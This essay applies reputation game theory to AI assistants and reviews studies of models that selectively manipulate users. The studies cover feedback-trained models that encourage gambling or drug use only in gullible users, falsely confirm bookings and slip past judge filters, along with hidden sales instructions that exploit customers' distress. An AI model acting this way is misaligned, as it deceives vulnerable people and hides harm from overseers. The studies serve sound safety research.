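Gaps in the record aren't always harmful. In *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) study players who learn about each other from a record of past actions that omits the private signals behind them. The players sort past situations into a few broad classes and estimate how often people cooperate in each. The resulting beliefs are wrong, but in some equilibria they are the players' reason to cooperate. Users who read an AI's record crudely could therefore do better or worse than careful ones, depending on the mistake they make.

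### Who gets the costly recommendation?

Applying the theorem to an AI assistant is an inference, and the payoffs below are invented. Suppose the assistant recommends either basic or comprehensive insurance. Half of its users need comprehensive cover, and outsiders can see that it recommends comprehensive cover half the time. That rate matches users' needs, but two simple rules would produce it. The assistant could recommend comprehensive cover only to users who need it, or only to users who don't.

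A strategic assistant's preferred rule depends on how its owner makes money. An independent adviser earns a commission but must refund part of it if the cover proves unsuitable. An insurer keeps the premium and pays the claims, so it earns most from comprehensive policies held by people who never need them.

| Owner and recommendation | User needs comprehensive cover | User doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
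| Adviser, comprehensive | 4 | 2 |
| Adviser, basic | 1 | 1 |
| Insurer, comprehensive | 2 | 4 |
| Insurer, basic | 1 | 1 |

Both owners would like to sell everyone the comprehensive policy if nobody were watching. The public record can stop them, because people who know that only half of users need the policy would notice if everyone were sold it. With that record in place, the adviser's assistant averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 by matching people correctly and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 by reversing the match, while the insurer's assistant averages 1.5 from the correct match and 2.5 from the reverse.

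Users who understand these incentives can therefore trust the adviser's assistant without seeing whether its advice suited anyone. They should guard against the insurer's assistant unless they think it is probably committed to giving good advice. This also hurts the insurer, which may be unable to persuade people that its assistant is honest even when it is.

The favorable result for the adviser holds only if its assistant still earns more from correct matches when users are wary, for instance because some of them follow the recommendation anyway. If wary users ignored it entirely, the assistant would gain nothing from being right, and their suspicion could sustain itself. Luo and Wolitzky similarly require that careful cooking cost the chef more with bad fish, whether or not diners trust him.

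Users also need to know how the owner makes money, because the theorem assumes a single strategic type whose payoffs everyone understands. It extends to several strategic types if they share the same best commitment and that commitment is confound-defeating for all of them, but an adviser and an insurer don't meet those conditions. If an assistant's commissions are secret, users can't tell which half of the table applies to them, and they learn much less from the same record.

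A flat commission with no refunds is a borderline case. If comprehensive cover earns 3 and basic cover 1 whoever buys them, both rules average 2, and the assistant has no reason to prefer either. A small penalty for bad advice would break the tie. Luo and Wolitzky show this for a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. If he is slightly worse off when he recommends convicting an innocent person than a guilty one, a patient prosecutor can secure his best commitment payoff, even though the judge never learns who was guilty in earlier cases. By analogy, training that gave a model even a mild aversion to unsuitable advice could settle which users it advises to buy comprehensive cover when the commission is the same for all of them. It would have little effect on the insurer's assistant, which gains a lot by reversing the match.

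In practice, outsiders can judge some cases but not others. Suppose they can tell what 96% of the insurer's customers need from public facts, such as whether a house is on a flood plain. The assistant gives these customers good advice because the record would show its mistakes. Among the other 4%, it recommends comprehensive cover to the half who don't need it and basic cover to the half who do. Half of this group would get each recommendation under good advice too, so the record looks right even if it separates clear cases from unclear ones. If good and bad advice are worth the same to users as service and exploitation in the assistant game, a user who doesn't know whether outsiders can judge her case expects 2.88 from relying and 1.96 from guarding. All users therefore rely on the assistant, even though it gives the wrong advice in every unclear case.

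## Is there evidence that AI systems treat some users worse than others?

Researchers have trained a language model that treats most users well and a few badly, although nobody told it to distinguish between them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded the model for pleasing simulated users, and it learned which ones it could please by encouraging them to do harmful things. Other experiments have found newer models treating people differently depending on their wealth or emotional state. None of these experiments varied the chance that other users would find out, so they can't show that an AI was protecting its reputation.

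A difference in treatment can be strategic, if the AI works out whom it can safely exploit, or learned, if training rewarded the AI for treating some people worse. It can also be an accident that benefits nobody.

### Learning whom to exploit

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 as those users would. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and used the updated model in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect because it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question.

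They used four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users want to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs, and give high ratings to a chatbot that encourages them.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool always fails, but users can't see the error message.
- In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip their medication. Those who do it enjoy it, and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
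- In the political setting, users like a chatbot that agrees with them.

When every user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. It praised drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views.

The most relevant test of selective exploitation used the therapy setting, with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model could read notes about each user, which described the susceptible 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. It learned to encourage harmful conduct in the susceptible users while still giving the others sensible advice. In one comparison, a restaurant owner says he has been shouting at his staff and his wife. The model suggests that he look for the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as open to feedback, but tells him to shout more when they describe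 him as believing the chatbot is never wrong.

The published ratings show how training on a mixed population differs from training on susceptible users alone.

| Model | Average rating from susceptible users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Trained with only susceptible users | 8.6 | 1.4 |

The model trained only on susceptible users encourages everyone, and the other users strongly dislike it. The model trained on the mixed population pleases both groups more than the original did. When 2% of users are susceptible, its average rating rises from about 6.7 to 7.1, so a developer watching the average would think the update had gone well. The previous section explained that an average can hide a badly treated minority, but here even a breakdown by group would mislead the developer, because the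 users the model harms also rate it higher.

These ratings also give a rough idea of how sure the model has to be that a user is susceptible before it exploits her. Encouraging a susceptible user raises her rating from 4.3 to 8.6, while encouraging anyone else lowers the rating from 6.8 to 1.4. Encouragement therefore raises the expected rating if the chance that a user is susceptible is above about 55%. When only 2% of users are susceptible, reaching that threshold takes a clue that is about 60 times as common among them as among other users. When half are susceptible, a clue that is 1.25 times as common is enough. This calculation is inferred from the published averages and does not appear in the paper. It suggests that the model treats most users well because encouraging one of them by mistake would lead to a bad rating. This differs from the leakage rule, in which fear of public exposure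 protects users, because this training included no public.

Notes that call someone gullible are an unusually clear clue. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues made half of the users susceptible and tried other clues. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the red group even faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another, there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell users apart after one message but did better after a second exchange. In the hardest version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to identify the susceptible users during the conversation.

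In these last two versions, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with independent users. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the proportion of susceptible users, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the 2% test.

### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. One measures sycophancy by how far a model's accuracy shifts when the user states an opinion about the answer. The average shift was 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% susceptible users. On a toxicity test, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts fell from 12% to 10%. These tests include no notes describing the user as gullible, so they don't prompt the model to behave badly.

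Williams and colleagues then tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful conduct in the therapy setting, but they did improve the test scores. The shift in accuracy fell to 0.06 and the toxicity rate to 4%, both better than before the training on user ratings. A developer who published those scores in a system card would be reporting them honestly but would still lead readers to trust the model too much.

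Using another model as a judge worked better, but not reliably. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it classed as harmful before the next round of training. In the therapy and political settings it caught most of the harmful ones, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned a worry about subtitles, and the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. The safeguard therefore led to exploitation that an outsider reading the record would find harder to recognise than a false booking confirmation.

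Language models played all the users in the study, and the 2% is an assumption rather than an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful encouragement. The settings are also artificial, since no real booking tool fails every time. Harmful conduct also rose after the same kind of training in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one model. But those models also date from 2024, and no other study in this section repeats the training on a current model.

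The model learned this behavior, and nothing suggests that it took its reputation into account. Each therapy conversation was a single reply and a rating, so there were no later rounds in which reputation could matter. This fits the earlier description of a training process whose effective discount factor between conversations is close to zero.

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always claimed that the harmful advice was for the user's own good, though in one case it also wrote that it needed to keep the user coming back to therapy. The training couldn't have rewarded it for keeping the user coming back. The researchers warn that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

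### Selling to customers in trouble

The closest test on recent models gives them a reason to exploit people and examines which people they exploit. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 models play a company's chat assistant. The researchers first ask each model which of two options it would recommend, and keep only cases where it clearly prefers one. They then add an instruction, hidden from the customer, to get the customer to take the other option. In one example, an airline customer can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommends the refund all 20 times without the instruction. When given the instruction, it tells a customer who is short of money that the voucher makes sense because things are so tight.

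Most models followed the instruction to push a chosen option. Nine open models did so in 54% of replies, compared with 14% without the instruction. Google's Gemini models did so in 87% to 91%.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models single out vulnerable people by comparing pairs of messages that differ in one sentence. For example, one customer says that money is extremely tight, and the other says that money is not an issue. The researchers counted how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's option, decide quickly or stop asking others. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the hidden instruction raised this rate for the vulnerable customer than for the other one.

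| Models and hidden instruction | Customer is distressed | Customer is short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, plain instruction | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Nine open models, points for each success | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| Nine open models, told to hide the goal | 0.4 (not significant) | 10.2 |
| Newest Gemini model, plain instruction | 19.4 | 21.6 |

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble against them. The operator had told the models what to sell, but the plain instruction didn't mention vulnerability, so the models used this method without being told to. The version of the instruction with points also included a request to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears. The targeting probably comes from what the models learned about persuasion in training. For example, most of the sentences that used a customer's money trouble presented the cost as a saving or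 an investment.

Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the company's option in 31% of replies but was 6.7 percentage points less likely to use money trouble as an argument when the customer actually had it. GPT-6.1-sol followed the hidden instruction in at most 2.1% of replies. The older GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the open models, so developers can apparently reduce this conduct. The results don't show how OpenAI reduced it or whether it meant to.

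One result fits poorly with a strategic explanation. Under the leakage rule, an AI would prefer to exploit people who are unlikely to notice or to be heard. Two of the customers' statements come close to describing such people: "I don't really understand how these things work" and "I have nobody in my life to talk this through with." But the open models used a customer's lack of knowledge 3.4 percentage points less than they used the opposite statement, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. The models seem to use whatever gives them an argument for the sale. This is only weak evidence against strategy, because the measure counts replies that mention the customer's situation, and a model could exploit someone's ignorance without mentioning it.

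The experiment covers single replies to invented customers, and two language models labelled the results. The models agreed less about whether a reply exploited someone than about whether it pushed an option, though human checks on a sample supported the labels. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone would have taken the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment on this by Sabour and colleagues, in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful, so later users couldn't learn about the steering from ratings like these.

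An outsider who reads the conversation can often recognise exploitation but may not be able to tell who is responsible. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector that could distinguish exploitative from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. When the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling whether the company had set one.

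### Who escapes a sponsored recommendation

An assistant that follows the same policy with every customer can still leave some worse off than others. Companies have begun putting ads in AI answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and was reportedly earning about $100 million a year from them within six weeks. The paper follows up an earlier study of 23 leading models. When the operator gently encouraged it, most of those models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

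The follow-up tested ten open models and two from OpenAI, and added four short requests that a customer could make to get around the sponsorship, such as asking for a table. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in the OpenAI models.

A shopper who knows this trick gets a fair comparison, while one who doesn't may pay double. The difference comes from what shoppers know, not from the model singling anyone out. The outcome is still close to selective exploitation, since the people most able to expose the steering are the least likely to experience it. That last point is an inference, because the paper measured what models recommend, not which customers think to ask. Steering may be a bigger problem in conversation than on a web page. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people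 can scroll past sponsored search results, block them or learn to recognise them, because they are separate from the rest of the page.

### Differences that nobody asked for

Personal assistants can also sort people by wealth without instruction from a seller. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials with 13 models that acted as a user's own agent and chose among flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. They invented 32 users who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models chose from the same 200 options at the same prices for every user, and the users' requests did not mention income. A typical request was "I have a meeting in Chicago."

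Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. On average, the agents recommended flights that cost $85 more when the user was wealthier, and $51 less when the user was poorer, than when they knew nothing about the user.

The agents could infer what users earned from emails unrelated to the trip. Hiding financial information nearly removed the gap for flights. Hiding other information didn't help, and sometimes widened the gap. Hiding users' employment from GPT-5.5 increased its gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because it relied more on the remaining financial details.

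A price gap isn't necessarily bad treatment, since a wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat and a poorer one may be glad of the cheaper flight. Bad treatment is easier to identify when users ask for the cheapest option, and Priyanshu and colleagues report that some agents still took wealth into account when users did so. In one example, an agent recommended a $601 business-class ticket to a user who wanted the most affordable fare, when a $91 ticket was available.

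No seller had told these agents to charge more, so the gap looks like a side effect of training models to personalise their answers. The gap matters for the theory because selective exploitation requires an AI to estimate what it could gain from each person, and these agents already make something like that estimate. If a developer earned a commission on each sale, training that rewarded revenue could develop this ability further, though no study discussed here has tested this.

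*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether the accuracy of answers depends on who is asking, by placing short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B all answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was largest for non-native speakers with little education. On the science questions, the differences were smaller and not always statistically significant.

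Claude Opus also refused to answer these less educated, non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking in 44% of cases. Sometimes it said a question was too technical for someone with their background, but answered the same question correctly for other people.

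Nobody gained from the worse treatment, so it looks accidental. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. The training data may contain human prejudice against non-native speakers, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that confirm their own mistakes. The biographies were somewhat exaggerated and the models are from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

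Publicity may be less effective against accidental bias than against strategic exploitation. A strategic AI stops exploiting people when exposure becomes likely enough, but an accidental bias continues until a developer finds it and has a reason to correct it.

### What real conversations show

Most of the results so far come from experiments with invented users, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for signs that the AI was weakening people's grip on reality or their control over their own lives. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 300,000 such conversations daily. About 76,000, possibly including some of the same conversations, would have a severe potential to distort the user's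 view of reality.

Vulnerability and other aggravating factors were associated with a greater risk of this kind of harm. This doesn't show that the model treated vulnerable people worse than it would have treated anyone else who said the same things. People in distress ask about different subjects, and the risk varied by subject. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and carried very little risk, while the riskier subjects were much less common.

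If users susceptible to selective exploitation were as rare as the one-in-300 figure, the earlier calculation implies that a model trained on ratings would need a clue roughly 370 times as common among them as among other people. One message might not provide such a clue, but months of stored conversations could. This is a rough inference, because a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward harmful encouragement.

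Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful real-world actions come from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. They say it isn't public whether the platform in another prominent case does so. They think such training could explain what the chatbot said in one of the reported cases, but a handful of news reports can't establish that.

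None of the studies discussed here reports a deployed AI deliberately choosing users to exploit because they were profitable or unlikely to be heard. This is weak evidence of good conduct, because an AI that chose its victims well would draw few complaints, and researchers outside the company rarely see the private histories that would reveal a pattern.

### Do models behave better when others can see?

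If an AI treats people well to protect its reputation, it should behave differently when its conduct is public. The most relevant experiments have language models play games with each other.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways of sustaining cooperation in games where each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. With repetition, the same models play each other many times, a situation like that of a returning user who knows only her own history. With reputation, each model is shown how its partner has behaved towards others, as in a public record. Reputation worked significantly less well than repetition. Giving models more detail about a partner's past, including how that partner's own partners had behaved, worked slightly worse than giving them less.

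Under both arrangements, the models often mentioned trust or strategic influence when explaining their choices, so they do seem to recognise that their conduct can affect how they are treated later. But they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the theory, a record of good conduct never makes the next player more suspicious. A model that built a good reputation among such partners would gain little from it. Since the partners here were also models, this is only weak evidence of how an AI would behave towards people.

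Earlier results also suggest that some models behave differently when a game is repeated. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested older models in a trust game, in which one player sends points to another, who decides how many to return. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points when the game was repeated than when it was played once, but Google's Bard didn't.

Cooperation in reputation games can be hard to interpret. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among self-interested models, criticises two earlier experiments, one because it included agents that were altruistic from the start and the other because its games had a fixed end. Self-interested players who reason backwards from the last round would never cooperate in a game with a fixed end, so models that do may simply be imitating how people behave.

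The most direct way to isolate the effect of publicity is to keep the game the same and change only what the model is told about its audience. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a set of tests for small open models. The model is told either that future opponents will see its choice or that its choice is anonymous. Each game lasts only one round, so a model would never benefit from cooperating more in public. If it did so anyway, that would look more like a learned habit than a calculation about the future.

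In their longer games, Jung and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step tended to put immediate gains first. After a brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds, several of these models cooperated more with partners who cooperated in return. A model's patience may therefore depend partly on its instructions, so an operator could increase or reduce it by changing a sentence in the prompt. Similarly, in the simulated expert markets described earlier, the effect of reputation varied with the objective that researchers gave the models.

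None of these experiments has an AI deal with many people in turn, some of whom can see how it treated the others. A direct test of selective exploitation would need this setup and a reason for the AI to exploit some people more than others.

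## Do people withdraw their trust when an AI behaves badly?

Reputation can restrain an AI only if users guard against it after learning that it has exploited someone. In laboratory markets, people respond to bad conduct, though less strongly than the theory assumes. People respond much less to an AI's wrong answers when a convincing explanation hides the error.

### Laboratory markets

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a lending game eight times in a row. A lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets the loan decides whether to repay. Most borrowers earn more by keeping the money, but the experimenters set a small chance that a borrower earns more by repaying. As in the chain store game, even a borrower who earns more by keeping the money should in theory repay at first, then default more and more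 often towards the end.

After many repetitions of the eight rounds, people played roughly as predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer. Camerer and Weigelt calculate that this was rational if lenders brought with them a "homemade" prior, a belief that there was an extra 17% chance that a borrower preferred to repay. In the chain store game with b = 1/2, raising the prior from 1% to 18% keeps competitors out until the last two towns instead of the last six.

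Later experiments with the same game produced similar results with the original payoffs. But when the borrowers' payoffs changed, behaviour didn't shift in the direction the theory predicts, and homemade priors couldn't explain why.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested something closer to an online marketplace in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* A buyer and a seller each start a round with 35 cents. If the buyer sends her money, the seller can ship the item, which leaves both with 50 cents, or keep the money, which leaves him with 70 and her with nothing. Buying pays on average only if the chance of shipment is above 70%. In the experiment, 144 students played 30 rounds in one of three markets. In the first, buyers met a new seller each time and knew nothing about him. In the second, they also met a new seller each time but saw an accurate record of his past shipments.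 In the third, the same two people traded throughout.

| | New sellers, no record | New sellers, public record | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who bought, all rounds | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| Buyers who bought from a seller with no history | 65% | 77% | 93% |

Buyers used the public record. They bought 65% of the time if the seller had shipped his last order, and 33% of the time if he hadn't. But those who bought from a seller who had just cheated someone earned 17 cents on average, about half of what they would have had by keeping their money.

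This weak response reduces a seller's reason to behave well. Keeping the money without shipping earns him 20 cents more than shipping. If cheating lowers the chance of each later sale from 65% to 33%, and an honest sale is worth 15 cents to him, he loses about 5 cents per later encounter. The damage would have to last for five encounters to make cheating unprofitable. This is an inference from the published averages, and the experiment didn't measure how long the damage lasted. Sellers did seem to care about later sales, since trade collapsed in the last two rounds, when a good record was no longer worth much.

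The theory predicts as much trade with an accurate public record as with a single partner, since buyers have the same information about the seller in both. But pairs who stayed together completed 1.8 times as many trades as those in the public market. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a buyer who tries an untested seller can use what she learns if she keeps the same partner, while in the public market she takes the risk and later buyers benefit. Buying from a seller with no history in that market earned 31 cents on average, less than not buying. The language models in *CoopEval* also cooperated more when they played the same partner repeatedly than when they relied on reputation.

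If AI users behave like these buyers, their own experiences will affect them more than news of other people's. That would give regular users some protection, provided they can recognise bad treatment, but the public record would protect everyone else less.

Data from real marketplaces show the same general pattern, though under less controlled conditions. Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser studied five months of eBay data, Bolton and colleagues report, and 89% of encounters were between people who traded with each other only once. Sellers with good reputations were more likely to sell their items, and other field studies found that they could charge more. Reputation may not explain the whole difference, because a seller with a good record may also write better descriptions or pack items more carefully.

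The records are also biased. On eBay, buyers left feedback only about half the time, and Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels find that traders retaliate against negative reviews, which discourages people from writing them. Retaliation should be less of a problem with AI assistants, which don't usually rate their users in public. A bigger problem is that some users don't notice when an assistant has treated them badly, so they don't report it.

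### Trust in wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions, with an AI's answer and explanation for each one. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, in random order. A language model wrote all the explanations in a range of styles, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

In about 65% of cases, participants said they had based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases they rated right answers 4.59 on average and wrong answers 4.53, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with average ratings of 5.76 and 4.47, but they were a minority.

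Trust also depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, wrong answers got a trust rating of 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more on questions about biology and medicine, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. The most persuasive wrong explanations looked like expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

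Whether an answer was right or wrong also had almost no effect on trust in the next one, changing the rating by about 0.01 points. Average trust fell from 4.9 at the start to about 4.5 near the end, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. Participants were also asked about their trust in AI in general before and after the study. 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and 10.9% moved the other way.

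Longer runs of errors do seem to reduce trust. Fan and colleagues find that the more wrong answers participants had detected in a row, the less they trusted the next answer, with a rank correlation of −0.28 (0 means no relationship, and −1 or 1 a perfect one). Trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after one detected error and nearly 2.0 after ten. Runs of sound advice had the opposite effect, with a correlation of 0.32.

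These correlations are weaker evidence of learning than they look, because part of both may come from lasting differences between trusting and suspicious people. An error counted as detected if the participant rated it 1 to 3, so a person who distrusts everything will produce long runs of detected errors and then another low rating. Each participant saw only ten right answers, scattered at random among 30 wrong ones, so ten in a row would almost never happen. The longest runs of "sound advice" therefore probably consist of answers that participants trusted, whether or not they were right.

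Some groups penalised wrong answers much less than others. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while those aged 65 and over, a small group, rated them 1.07 points lower. The gap was 0.19 points for people with little formal education or some college, and nearly 0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's degree. Under the leakage rule, people who notice fewer errors are less likely to expose an AI that exploits them, but this is an inference because the AI in this experiment didn't choose whom to mislead.

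The experiment lasted about 45 minutes, and participants lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer. Someone who loses money by following an assistant's advice may respond more strongly if she finds out that the advice caused the loss.

### What usage figures can and can't show

ChatGPT's weekly user total is weak evidence of whether people withdrew their trust after the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Everyone had the update for only about four days, so it would hardly affect a weekly total, and the total could have risen even if the episode harmed OpenAI.

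Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service with 500 million users would normally grow by 5% next month, to 525 million. If an incident drives away 2% of its present users, it still grows to 515 million. The public sees an increase of 15 million, even though 10 million people left because of the incident.

User counts also don't show when people keep using an AI but become more guarded, which makes them worth less to it. Revenue can miss this change too. OpenAI's reported income from ads in ChatGPT measures what advertisers paid, and users may have started checking recommendations more carefully during the same period.

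A developer could measure how misconduct affects trust by comparing people who experienced it with similar people who didn't, over the same weeks. Developers often release updates in stages, so if they choose at random who gets a bad version first, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The comparison should cover how often people return, whether they act on advice without checking it, and whether they take sensitive questions elsewhere. It should also continue for months after the developer fixes the problem, because some misconduct, such as flattery, may raise usage at first and lower it later.

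Outsiders could compare an assistant's growth with that of its rivals before and after an incident. This would account for industry-wide growth, but it would understate the damage if the incident made people trust every assistant less.

### When users can leave for good

The 1989 theorem allows for a few rounds in which users doubt the AI, because the AI can always win them over later. That argument fails if doubting users leave and the game ends. In the assistant game with a prior of 1%, users can doubt the AI in up to six rounds. If the service has a 20% chance of losing its market and closing in each of those rounds, its chance of surviving all six is only 26%. A more patient AI values later rounds more but is no more likely to reach them.

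*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* studies this problem in a model where the players' actions determine the chance that the game ends after each round. It gives two conditions under which a long-run player building a reputation still gets its Stackelberg payoff.

The first condition is that the player must be willing to take its Stackelberg action when it gets the greatest possible reward for doing so. This depends on the chance of survival as well as on δ. Suppose an AI in the assistant game doesn't discount the future, and the game has a 90% chance of continuing if it serves and a 50% chance if it exploits. By always serving users who rely on it, it earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. By exploiting, it earns 3 now and then 1 per round from users who guard, for a total of 4, so it prefers to serve. But if the chances of survival are only 30% and 20%, always serving earns 2.86 and exploiting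 earns 3.25, so even a perfectly patient AI exploits.

The other condition is that users must expect the AI to build a reputation whenever it has a reason to. The paper ensures this by assuming that users' choices depend only on their current belief about the AI's type. Once they are certain that it is strategic, they guard, whatever else has happened. If both conditions hold, the AI takes its Stackelberg action in every round, and users trust it from the start.

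Without the condition on beliefs, there can be equilibria in which the long-run player's payoff is arbitrarily low, however patient it is. For example, users might promise to treat an AI generously in future if it reveals today that it is strategic. The promise makes revealing itself worthwhile, even though the game will probably end today if it does, before the AI can collect the reward.

One user's departure doesn't end the game for a developer with millions of users, though a mass departure might. The result applies more directly to a private relationship, where the user is playing only one game and ends it by leaving.

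A strong desire to survive doesn't always help the other side either. In the paper's main application, the long-run player is a government that deters revolts by punishing dissidents, and a more patient government is at least as harsh as a less patient one.

### Switching and competition

Many users can leave an assistant but would lose something by doing so, such as stored records or habits built around it. As an invented example, suppose a user knows how often each assistant exploits people, and would lose 30 units in the assistant game by switching to a rival that always serves. If her present assistant exploits her in a fraction e of conversations, she loses 3e per conversation by staying and relying on it. Switching is worthwhile only if e is above 10% when she has 100 conversations ahead of her, or above 1% when she has 1,000. A developer that makes switching harder can therefore exploit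 people more often before they leave, and its usage figures will look healthy while it does so.

In laboratory markets, competition seems to make a good record more valuable. Buyers who could choose between sellers usually avoided those with bad reputations, even at a substantial discount. Reliable feedback combined with enough competition also removed much of the advantage of keeping the same partner.

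Competition may even help when every available AI has the wrong goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a doctor who consults several AI models, each made by a drug company. Each model's goal includes both good treatment for the patient and prescriptions for its maker's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and a prescription for its maker's drug is worth an extra 1 to each model. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, exactly one model gets the extra 1. Averaging the two models' goals therefore cancels out their biases and leaves the doctor's own goal plus a constant of one half.

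Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the models' goals, plus a constant, comes close to the user's own goal. They show that if she tries all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best, she does almost as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model. This is because if she were doing badly, a better outcome for her would raise the weighted average of the models' payoffs, so at least one developer would gain from it. That developer could bring it about by offering her a better model, which she would then choose.

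The condition fails if the models share a bias. If the doctor could also prescribe nothing, both drug companies' models would favour a prescription, and no weighting of the two would cancel that bias. Similarly, competition between assistants that all earn commissions may protect users from buying the wrong product, but not from buying something they don't need.

The result also assumes that developers commit to their models' behavior, as they do when they fix a model's weights, and that the user can work out how well each model would serve her. An evaluation period gives her little protection if the model behaves differently afterwards or treats her worse than it treated its testers. She would then need reputation, or something else, to deter either.

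### Who gets the blame?

When an assistant exploits someone, people may blame that version of the model, the company that made it, or AI in general. How much the developer loses depends on which they blame. If they blame only the model, the developer can retire it and release another. If they blame the company, its other products lose trust too. If they blame AI in general, most of the harm falls on competitors.

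The marketplace experiment shows that blame can spread from one seller to others. In the market with a public record, no buyer met the same seller twice. When a seller had shipped his last order, 67% of buyers bought from him if their own previous purchase had arrived, but only 58% if another seller had cheated them. Honest sellers' sales therefore depended partly on how other sellers had behaved. Bolton and colleagues argue that this gives each seller too little reason to be trustworthy.

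The leakage rule suggests that exploitation could become more worthwhile for an AI if users blame all developers for its misconduct. In the earlier example, exposure reduced the AI's future payoffs by 1,000, so exploiting someone for an extra gain of 1 was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below one in a thousand. If users instead spread the same loss across all developers in proportion to market share, an offender with a tenth of the market loses only 100, and exploitation is worthwhile at any chance below one in a hundred. This calculation is an inference, and its numbers are invented. An experiment could test whether distrust spreads this way by telling people about misconduct by one assistant, then measuring how much they rely on its successor, the company's other products and a competitor's assistant.

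### What happens when users stop checking

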